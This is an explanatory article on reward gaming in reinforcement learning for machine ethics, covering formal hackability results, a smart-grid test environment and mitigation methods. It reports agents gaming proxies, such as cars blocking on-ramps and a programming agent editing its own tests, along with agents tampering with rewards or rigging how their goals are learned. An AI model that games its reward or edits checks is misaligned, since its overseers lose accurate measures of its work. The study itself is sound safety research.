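# Reward gaming and the judging of learning agents in machine ethics

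## Learning agents, rewards and machine ethics

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically. Reinforcement learning can train such systems by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers who combine the two need something that can judge the program's behaviour against moral values or norms and express the verdict as a score. If the score only roughly represents what the designers meant, the program may find ways to raise it that serve their purpose badly. Researchers call this failure reward gaming or reward hacking.

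### How reinforcement learning works

A program that learns in this way is a learning agent. It acts in steps within an environment, such as a game, a simulated town or a real building. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current *state*, picks one of the available *actions*, and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives a toy example in which one action leaves the agent in the same state 95% of the time and moves it to another state the other 5%. This setup is a Markov decision process if the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

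The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Training aims at a policy that earns as much as possible over the long run, so the quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets by how much:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count.

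Most of the methods in this field rest on one further quantity, the *Q-value*. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy from then on. An agent with a complete and correct table of Q-values would have nothing left to learn, since it could look up its state and take the action with the highest entry. At the start of training it has no such table, only guesses. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this kind, corrects one guess after every step:

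new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the gap between the old guess and what the agent has just experienced. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap to close.

Suppose the agent runs a house with a battery. One evening it stores energy instead of using it, an action with a Q-value of 4 in its table. This makes the house less comfortable, and the reward is −1. But the next state, a night with a full battery, has a best Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket comes to −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 4, and the entry rises from 4 to 4.4. Repeating the same experience would raise it to 4.76, and further repetitions would move it towards 8. The action's value rises despite the immediate penalty because of the state it leads to.

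The accuracy of the estimates depends on the agent's experience, so during training it has to try actions that look inferior as well as those that look best. This exploration is also how agents find behaviour that nobody had thought of. The update rule has no term for the designers' intentions, which affect the agent only through the reward, r.

A table with one entry for every state and action suits small problems, but takes far too much computation for something like chess, which has an enormous number of positions. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) explain in their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, that the usual remedy is a neural network that takes in the state and estimates the Q-values.

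### Machine ethics and value alignment

Chaput's doctoral thesis, in the chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, traces the name "machine ethics" to 1987 and the field's academic momentum to 2004 and 2005, when a first dedicated symposium took place. Much of the early work was about what an ethical machine would be. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent. An ethical-impact agent is any robot whose actions can help or harm people, whether or not its makers intended this. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify what is ethically relevant in a situation and decide what to do about it, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Machine ethicists aim for the explicit kind because it remains unclear whether anyone can build the full kind.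 An agent that has learned from an ethical reward is hard to place in this scheme, because it may behave well while all the reasoning about ethics happens in whatever computed the reward.

Value alignment, the effort to make machines behave in accord with human values, overlaps substantially with machine ethics. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, are not sure that the two disciplines disagree about anything fundamental, and see the difference as one of emphasis. Machine ethicists have often tried to build agents that conform to a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism (which judges actions by the welfare they produce) or Kant's ethics of duty, while alignment researchers do this less often. By the standards of machine ethics, a machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent, though alignment researchers seldom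 describe their goal that way.

For most of its history, machine ethics relied on logic. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the thinking behind the more recent shift to learning agents. On this view, moral good is one more goal that a user can specify, a designer can write any such goal into a reward function, and standard algorithms will then train the agent to pursue it. Knoks and Slavkovik call this view sensible but very general, and complain that it leaves unclear when an agent's behaviour deserves the label "moral". Most researchers have modified the reward function. Among the papers up to January 2024 that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, 22 do so, while 8 modify the policy and 3 modify the estimates of value.

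### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Researchers usually sort systems in machine ethics by where the ethics comes from. In a top-down system, people write out the principles, typically in logic, and the system reasons from them to a decision. Chaput gives the example of the Ethical Layer of Bremner and colleagues (2019), in which a planning module proposes sequences of actions and a second module checks each plan against explicit rules, blocks the unethical ones and asks for alternatives if necessary. People can read such rules, and engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that the program follows them. This gives strong assurance, but only about the rules as written.

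Moral rules for machines are hard to write. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. "Harm" means such different things in different settings that robots still cannot be given a general definition of it. Rules that are each sensible may also conflict. Chaput imagines a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, one aimed at a hospital and the other at a military base on which the country's defence depends. One rule favours protecting the hospital and another the base. A designer can rank the rules, but people also disagree about how to rank them. And a fixed set of rules does not adjust when circumstances or moral opinions change. Only one of the ten approaches that Nallur surveyed in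 2020 could adapt in that way.

Bottom-up systems learn from data or experience instead. GenEth, by Anderson and colleagues, induces a logical formula from professional ethicists' decisions in a range of cases. The formula covers those cases and extends to new ones. Wu and Lin (2018) used reinforcement learning, giving their agent a *task reward* for getting the job done plus an *ethical reward* that depends on how closely it behaves like an average human in a dataset. Designers can reuse the ethical reward in a new task almost unchanged. Methods like these handle complex environments and can learn preferences that nobody would have managed to formalise.

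The drawback of learning is that it is hard to know what the agent has learned. Chaput points out that people in a dataset drive too fast and act out of spite, and someone would have to read through the data to find out how often. A single measure of distance from human behaviour also cannot distinguish an agent that respects every value but one from an agent that half-respects them all. Tennant and colleagues add that learning needs many examples, that adversaries can poison the data, and that the agent may game its reward. The only reason available for a reward-trained agent's action is that it maximised the reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik do not regard as a justification.

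Hybrid approaches let the agent learn while explicit principles guide it. An early one, by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009), keeps a database of past cases. Before acting, the agent looks for a similar case and drops the action if the earlier verdict was unfavourable. If no case is close enough, it acts and a neural network evaluates the consequences. Someone has to supply the knowledge needed to judge similarity, which is the method's weak point. For example, if consuming 500 watt-hours of energy was acceptable yesterday, it takes such knowledge to decide whether 600 is acceptable today in slightly different conditions. In AJAR, a framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, each software judge assesses the agent's behaviour against one moral value. The framework converts the judgements into a number and combines it with the task reward, and the agent learns from the result.

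The usual argument for hybrids is that they keep the legibility of top-down systems and the adaptability of bottom-up ones. They can also inherit the problems of both, since people still have to write the principles and the agent still maximises a number. A hybrid with a readable judge gives people a better chance of finding the fault when the agent exploits the judge, because they can read the rule that allowed it.

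### The smart-grid simulator

Several experiments with judges of this kind use the same test environment, a simulated neighbourhood whose buildings share electricity. Vishwanath and colleagues describe it, along with a simulation of financial markets, as moderately sophisticated in a literature where many test cases are abstract grids with forbidden squares. In another chapter of the thesis, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, Chaput describes the design and explains why it does not use trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philosophers devised these problems to bring out the difference between killing and letting die. They are poor training material for a machine that mostly faces ordinary situations, where the right conduct may simply be to use no more power than one needs.

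Each building in the neighbourhood has a solar panel, a battery and a learning agent that manages its energy. All the buildings draw on a local source, such as a small hydroelectric plant, and are connected to the national grid, which the simulator treats as unlimited. At every step an agent sets six quantities in watt-hours: how much energy to consume from the local plant, consume from its battery, store from the plant, give back to the plant, buy from the national grid and sell. An action is therefore a vector of six continuous numbers, which rules out a simple table of Q-values. Chaput calculates that just two quantities, each running from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in whole units, make 1,001 × 1,001 combinations, or about a million. Six quantities would make about a billion billion.

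The buildings' hourly energy needs come from a public dataset of energy use in Anchorage, Alaska. A household can move up to 2,500 watt-hours in each of the six ways and store 500 in its battery; an office can move up to 14,100 and store 2,500; a school can move up to 205,000 and store 10,000. Each agent receives eleven observations, split so that neighbours cannot see one another's consumption. Three are private: its battery level, its comfort at the previous step and its running balance of money. The other eight are shared by all agents and include the hour, the energy available, the share of transactions that bypassed the national grid, and an index of how equally comfort is spread across the buildings.

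Chaput took four moral values from studies of what policy-makers should consider when they plan such grids, and rewrote them from a building's point of view.

| Moral value | Rule for judging an action |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | Good if it improves the building's own comfort |
| Affordability | Bad if it costs the building too much money |
| Inclusiveness | Good if it makes comfort more equal across the buildings |
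| Environmental sustainability | Good if it avoids buying from or selling to the national grid |

When energy is plentiful, an agent can satisfy all four values. *The SmartGrid use-case*, the documentation of the open-source simulator, describes how they conflict when energy is scarce. A building that consumes all it needs may leave another short, which would undermine inclusiveness. Buying from the national grid instead compromises sustainability and perhaps affordability, while going without compromises security of supply.

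### From a judgement to a number

Nobody could write down the correct six numbers for the school at eight o'clock on a winter morning, because they depend on the weather, the batteries and what every other building does at that moment. This rules out supervised learning, in which a program studies examples with the right answers attached. But once the school has acted, people can say a fair amount about how good the action was, such as whether the school's comfort improved, whether it paid too much and whether it left the houses short. Chaput's whole approach is based on the idea that designers who cannot name the best action in advance may still be able to judge one afterwards.

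The component or person that does this is the *judge*. It may be a human observer, a mathematical formula or, in Chaput's design, a group of programs that reason over readable moral rules. A reinforcement learner can use the judge's verdict only as a number. A simple pass or fail is a poor reward because few actions are wholly right or wrong, and an agent that has gone from terrible to mediocre needs a reward that reflects the improvement.

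With several agents in one environment, the judge must also decide whose behaviour it is scoring. If every building receives the same score for the state of the neighbourhood, a wasteful building benefits from the restraint of the rest. If each building's score depends only on its own results, it isn't rewarded for leaving anything for the others. Chaput reviews one compromise, the difference reward, which is the neighbourhood's actual score minus the score it would have had if the building had not acted. For example, if equality is 0.8 but would have been 0.9 had the school done nothing, the school's reward is −0.1. The calculation requires an estimate of the hypothetical score, which is easier to get in a simulator than in a real neighbourhood.

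Even a carefully built score measures something slightly different from the value it is named after. The sustainability rule counts exchanges with the national grid rather than emissions, so a building that sells spare solar power loses credit even if the sale replaces electricity from coal. A neighbourhood in which every building was equally short of energy would get a perfect score on inclusiveness alone. A learning agent receives only the score, without the purpose that a person would recognise from reading the two rules.

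## What reward gaming is and why most rewards can be gamed

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal. To help it learn, its designers give it a reward of 1 for every step it spends near the goal and 10 for arriving, which ends the episode (one run of the task). An agent next to the goal can arrive at once, for a return of 10, or circle the goal forever, for a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The two returns are equal when γ is 0.9. Above 0.9, circling has the higher return, which is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99, a common setting. If the reward for arriving is raised to 50, circling still has the higher return when γ is above 0.98.

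Trained agents do behave like this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. People do it too, and some universities have turned down their best applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

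### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward gaming. They compare policies by *expected return*, the average return over all the chance events in the environment. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. More exactly, two reward functions are *hackable* if the agent has some pair of policies π and π′ for which

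J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A tie does not count as a reversal, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that truly differ.

Suppose a cleaning robot has time each morning to clean either the kitchen and the bedroom, which are truly worth 1 each, or the attic, which is worth 1.5. Its designers forget to include the bedroom in the proxy reward.

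| Plan | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| Attic | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A robot that switches to the attic raises its proxy return from 1 to 1.5 but lowers its true return from 2 to 1.5. This happens because the proxy leaves out one room, even though it doesn't overvalue any room.

Some omissions are harmless. In the version that Skalse and colleagues use, the robot may clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, but one that leaves out two is hackable because it scores the remaining room above the other two together. An omission makes the proxy hackable when the omitted rooms are together worth more than the smallest nonzero difference between plans under the proxy. In the table above, that difference is 0.5 (the attic against the kitchen) and the missing bedroom is worth 1, so the proxy is hackable.

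Giving the same reward to rooms of different value can go wrong in a similar way. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the most valuable room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores the other two together above it, although they are worth only 2.5. A designer who had misjudged the value of one room would have no warning, because the proxy is the same in both cases.

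### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The harmless cases above depend on the robot making a definite choice about each room. Many reinforcement learners choose partly at random, with probabilities that training gradually adjusts. Suppose again that three rooms are truly worth 1 each and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, and that the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. If training raises the probability for the attic to 0.6 and lets the kitchen's fall to 0.3, the expected proxy return rises from 1 to 1.1 while the expected true return falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so this proxy is hackable when the robot can choose at random.

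Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any policy, random ones included, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that every policy earns the same under it, or if both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows both.) An agent can learn nothing from a trivial reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to write as the true reward. Any proxy that designers would want to use in place of the true reward is therefore hackable.

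The proof relies on *visit counts*. F(s, a) is the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The expected return of a policy is the reward for each state and action, multiplied by its visit count and added up:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, so each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are those counts, with one axis for every combination of state and action. Policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat surface, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Through any policy in the middle of the space of possible policies, there is one such surface for the true reward and one for the proxy. If the surfaces cross, they divide the neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and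 the true return lower. The agent can vary its probabilities slightly in any direction, so it could adopt a policy in that wedge. A pair of rewards avoids this only if the two surfaces coincide and have the same better side. Because returns are linear, rewards that agree in this way around one policy rank all policies the same way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without using linearity. Its proof compares the directions in which a small policy change improves each return. Unless those directions are the same everywhere, some change improves one return and worsens the other.

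Skalse and colleagues considered two ways of excluding policies that a competent agent would never use, but neither avoids the problem. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some small margin of the best, and the second keeps only policies that nearly always pick the same action in a given state. Both sets contain a policy that the agent can vary slightly in every direction, so the argument still applies.

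The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of policies, as it does when all its policies are deterministic, with one fixed action for each state. Then, for any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward towards its opposite produces such a proxy. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the proxy is the reward at the first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse it or score both policies the same.

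This recipe is of little use to designers because it starts from the true reward, and anyone who had that would not need a proxy. The resulting proxies also can't leave out much of the true reward's detail. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. They found that a proxy could give two of the policies equal value, but giving any three equal value made all four equal.

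A hackable reward won't necessarily be gamed, because hackability depends only on which policies exist, and an agent may never come across the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return also makes the pair hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward gaming in five. The theorem still means that designers can't rule out gaming by writing a better imperfect reward. They have to restrict the policies, limit the optimisation or look at what the agent does.

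### Doing worse than a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too demanding in *Correlated Proxies*, since almost no reward except the true one satisfies it. They also want a definition to distinguish sensible proxies from absurd ones. An agent rewarded for the exact opposite of what its designers wanted would behave terribly, but it would hardly be gaming its reward.

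Laidlaw and colleagues base their own definition on how people choose proxies. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick something measurable that tends to accompany success. The definition represents this ordinary behaviour by a *base policy*, such as the way human drivers drive. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

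One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps stood still. This raised average speed but made those drivers' commutes arbitrarily long. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this flaw in the proxy.

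Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tried. The table gives median true returns, where higher is better.

| Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average speed instead of commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
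| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | A small model of human preferences instead of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | Also pays for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The entry is missing because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model on its "true" reward. They found that this reward was only a better proxy, and that it too could be gamed with enough optimisation.

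Gaming may also start late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and true returns rise together at first, then the true return suddenly collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. Someone who checked the agent halfway through training would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

The two definitions can classify the same robot differently. In the first cleaning example, with the forgotten bedroom, suppose the base policy picks at random between doing nothing, cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the attic, and cleaning the kitchen and bedroom. The proxy correlates well with the true reward (r is about 0.81), and the base policy's average true return is 1.125. A robot that trains on the proxy will clean the attic, for a true return of 1.5. This is better than the base policy, so the robot is not gaming its reward by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.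 Now suppose the base policy instead cleans the kitchen and bedroom 80% of the time, cleans the attic 10% of the time, and does nothing 10% of the time. The correlation is still about 0.77, but the base policy now averages 1.75, so the same robot counts as gaming its reward. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy is hackable in both cases, even before any training.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism in general terms. Any policy can be chosen as the base policy, so an agent may do worse than a very good base policy without doing harm. A single threshold also provides no scale, since it puts a policy that falls just short of the base policy in the same class as one that falls disastrously short. Against Skalse and colleagues, they object that hackability does not show whether the agent's actual behaviour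 will be beneficial or harmful. They propose measuring performance against what would have happened with no agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline but is hardly a catastrophe, so they provide a scale by adding a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a simpler definition based on single actions, under which reward hacking occurs when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some action in some state. This is easy to work with, but it misses the forgotten bedroom, since that proxy never exceeds the true reward. It also gives false alarms. In a task that never ends, adding 100 to every reward makes them all far too high but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

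None of these formulas settles what experimenters should count as reward hacking. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a programming agent that edits the tests for its own code counts as hacking even if its final answer is correct. A definition based on outcome would not count that case. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a deliberately narrow definition for each environment, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a given strategy is a hack. The choice of definition matters more than usual in machine ethics because a norm typically concerns the act, while a return adds up the results. An agent might therefore break a norm and still do better on every return that was measured.

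### Tampering, wrong goals and faulty simulators

Reward gaming leaves the process that produces the reward intact. In *reward tampering*, the agent corrupts that process, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. A building in the smart-grid simulator of the previous section would be gaming its reward if it found a wasteful way of using energy that happened to score well under the comfort formula, and tampering with it if it altered the reading of its own comfort.

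The boundary between gaming a reward and tampering with it is not sharp. The tomato robot that stands where every plant looks watered hasn't touched its reward function, but it has made its own observations false. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, if the state description records its effects. On this view, an agent that tampers has exploited a gap in its reward function, as in any other case of gaming.

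Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes it as the pursuit of unintended objectives "despite correct training feedback". Suppose that during training a neighbourhood always runs short of energy in the evening, and the judge correctly rewards buildings for using less during shortages. An agent could earn the full reward by learning to use less in the evening. If the local plant then broke down at noon, the agent would consume as usual despite the shortage.

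One can tell these failures apart by the score the bad behaviour receives. If the judge works as designed and gives a high score, the agent has gamed the reward. If the score is high only because the agent has interfered with the readings, it has tampered. If the score is low, the score is correct and the agent has learned something other than what the judge rewards. In that last case, a better reward would not have helped, though training with shortages at other hours might have.

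Agents may also exploit their training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploits that come from a flawed reward from those that come from a loosely constrained environment, where the reward may be reasonable but the agent finds a glitch that lets it skip the challenge. Designers fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment, although the two overlap. For example, the smart-grid simulator has an unlimited national grid, so a policy that relies on buying any amount of electricity at any moment could earn returns that no real neighbourhood would see.

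*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this problem. If a simulator and reality rank policies differently, and neither ranks them all equal, then some policy is better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. In this case, the paper also limits how large the reversal can be, and the limit depends on the discount factor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001. With γ = 0.9, no policy can beat another by more than 0.1 in the simulator and lose to it by more than 0.1 in reality. That limit is a hundredth of the highest possible return, which is 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 10, a tenth of the highest possible return of 100. A far-sighted agent therefore has more to gain from a small error, as with the agent that circles its goal.

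### The ethical judge is a proxy too

When an ethical judge's verdicts are used as a reward, they stand in for what people value, and the agent will optimise the verdicts. This is true even if the judge consists entirely of readable moral rules. Another chapter of Chaput's thesis, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, illustrates such a judge with a rule about buying from the national grid. Under this rule, buying at most 100 watts supports the neighbourhood's autonomy, and through it environmental sustainability, while buying more defeats it.

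Over one day of hourly steps, a building that buys 100 watt-hours every hour, whether it needs them or not, passes the rule 24 times. A building that buys 300 watt-hours in one cold hour and nothing for the rest of the day passes 23 times and fails once. The first building takes 2,400 watt-hours from the national grid, eight times as much as the second, yet this rule gives it the better record. This is the kind of reversal in the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Other judges, such as one for affordability, might still discourage the first building, but then the designers are relying on those judges to make up for this one's error.

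*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three kinds of mistake, distinguished by Pan and colleagues, that can produce such a gap. An ethical judge can make any of them. *Misweighting* gives the right concerns the wrong relative importance, for example by counting affordability as heavily as security of supply in a neighbourhood where a power cut would endanger someone's life. An *ontological* error measures the wrong thing, such as purchases from the national grid instead of environmental damage. A *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A judge that compares comfort only within the neighbourhood makes this mistake if the neighbourhood's purchases cause shortages next door. Judges that apply norms have the same weakness, and Alcaraz compares learning agents' avoidance of norms to reward hacking.

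Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewarding an agent for a narrow task may endanger broader human values, because the narrow reward is a proxy for those values and, by their theorem, the pair is hackable. An ethical reward is meant to close the gap between the task reward and those values, and a good one may well remove the worst behaviour. But the sum of the two rewards is still an imperfect proxy, so the theorem applies to it as well.

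The formal results assume a true reward, and morality may not have one. People disagree about values, and some scholars doubt that any reward function can express them. The definition by Skalse and colleagues is still largely usable, because it needs only rankings. Someone can judge that the building with the 2,400 watt-hours behaved worse than the other, and so see that the rule got it wrong, without giving either a number. The lack of a true reward is a bigger problem for the theorem, because its proof requires both rankings to come from reward functions. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas the smart-grid agents observe and choose continuous quantities. It would apply to them if these quantities were rounded to whole units.

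Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it agrees with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. Average speed met that condition for human drivers, and an ethical judge meets it if it agrees with people about how existing buildings use energy. The self-driving cars blocked the ramps only after they began to optimise average speed, so a judge most needs checking on the cases that a trained agent produces.

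## Revising, constraining or learning the reward

When designers catch an agent gaming its reward, they usually work out from its behaviour which part of the reward it is exploiting, edit that part and train the agent again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this the common recourse. They suspect that it is slow and ad hoc, and that it takes more knowledge of reinforcement learning than many experts in other fields have. The method also relies on somebody recognising the exploit, and the edited reward is still a proxy for what the designers want.

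Under the rule in the previous section, a building does well if it buys at most 100 watt-hours an hour from the national grid, and one building gamed the rule by buying 100 every hour. If the designers add a daily limit of 1,000 watt-hours, that building can still buy 100 in each of ten hours, whether it needs the energy or not, and pass every check. A neighbour that buys 300 in one cold hour and nothing for the rest of the day still fails. The daily limit cuts the waste by more than half, but the first building still has a better record than the neighbour, which buys less than a third as much.

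Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automated the editing. Designers train an agent on the current reward, and people then choose between its runs and those of a reference policy. A neural network learns a correction from these choices, and the correction is added to the original reward before the next round of training. Many corrections would fit the same choices, so two extra terms narrow them down. One keeps the correction near zero on runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The other applies where the original ranking was wrong, and favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's, because most known exploits come from rewards that are too high.

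They tested this on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks described earlier. After two corrections, their agents scored higher on the true reward than every alternative in three of the tasks, and in traffic they matched agents whose reward came entirely from preferences. The method still worked with an untrained reference policy. But each method had only three training runs, and a program with access to the true reward simulated the human choices. In the insulin task, agents that trained for longer on the repaired reward eventually got worse, so that reward probably still had a flaw they could exploit.

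*IR³* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by splitting a learned reward into a clean part and a hacking part. Designers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone or on the clean part minus the hacking part. They can also cap the hacking part and raise the penalty whenever the model exceeds the cap.

### When the agent can influence its own reward

An agent has little to gain by influencing a patch that designers make after training. But if people keep revising the reward while the agent optimises it, the agent may earn more by steering the revisions. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can go wrong in this case.

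Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions affect which reward function it can expect to end up with. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. An agent may even accept a sure loss to rig the process. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the goal, the child still asks her, for a return of 9 instead of 1.

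They then trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer defined the correct goal. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent learned to avoid asking, because its reward was an even mixture of the two goals until it asked. It went straight to the money, for a return of 4.9 under this mixture. Under the correct goal it earned −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

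An agent can still game a learning process that it cannot influence on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and its goal is a win for that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is not riggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

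One way to meet this condition is to refer to what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its instruction refers instead to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. In the grid, an agent whose goal was set by the answer the mother would have given fetched the stethoscope. This approach requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, and a reward that designers patch during operation is such a process.

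In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead filter the experience the agent learns from. The agent first learns to predict rewards and returns from experience that contains no exploits. When a later reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. In one test, the agent should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gives a spurious reward of 5. Copies that learned about this cell moved the box down to get the reward, and scored lower.

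In seven simulated tasks, agents with this filter did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the tasks with continuous actions. The filter doesn't help if the agent has already learned to value the wrong thing. For example, if the boat in the racing game learns early that power-ups are good, the filter will let through experience of circling to collect them. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that poor early estimates can entrench bad preferences. The agent would receive a designer's later patch as an unexpected reward, so the filter might well discard it.

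### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another defence leaves the reward as it is and limits how far the agent may depart from a trusted base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The agent maximises its proxy return minus a penalty for departing from that policy. Developers of language models have commonly based the penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the trained model's probabilities for responses differ from the original model's.

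Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing action probabilities can miss the danger when an agent acts over many steps. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time has almost the same action probabilities, but the patient's glucose may drift far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in what the two policies visit. Let μ(s, a) be the share of a policy's visits in which it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted as before. The agent then maximises

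proxy return − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a car stopped on a highway ramp accounts for 1% of visits under the base policy. If a new policy raises this to 2% and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.01. A rise to 50% makes χ² about 24. KL divergence grows much more slowly in such cases because it depends on the logarithm of how much more common a visit has become.

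Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty limits the damage. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

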